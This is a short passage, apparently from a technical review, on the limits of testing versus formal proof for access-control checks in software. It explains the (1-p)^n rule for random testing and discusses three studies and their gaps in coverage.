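A grid with no faults shows only that the tested requests got the right results. If a fault affects a proportion p of all requests, and a tester chooses n requests at random, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

Li and colleagues' 220 successful tests of direct access were not a random sample. If they had been, they would have ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a fault that affected more than about 1.4 percent of such requests. Even that would be a fairly weak guarantee against an attacker, who chooses requests deliberately and needs only one that works.

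A proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, which no set of tests can do, but someone has to check that those assumptions match the real system. Zhang and colleagues' analysis included paths that no benchmark had run. However, it left out global variables, which made up less than 2 percent of the sensitive objects, and could miss some changes to a variable after it was checked.

Zhu and Wang deliberately damaged the coverage of their register in 24 ways, and their software rejected every damaged version. Such a test can detect a listed entry that has lost its check or points to the wrong sink, but not an entry that nobody listed, which their proofs don't cover either. Matching the database's records to the decisions could reveal an unlisted route the first time somebody used it, but by then the contractor might already have copied the code.
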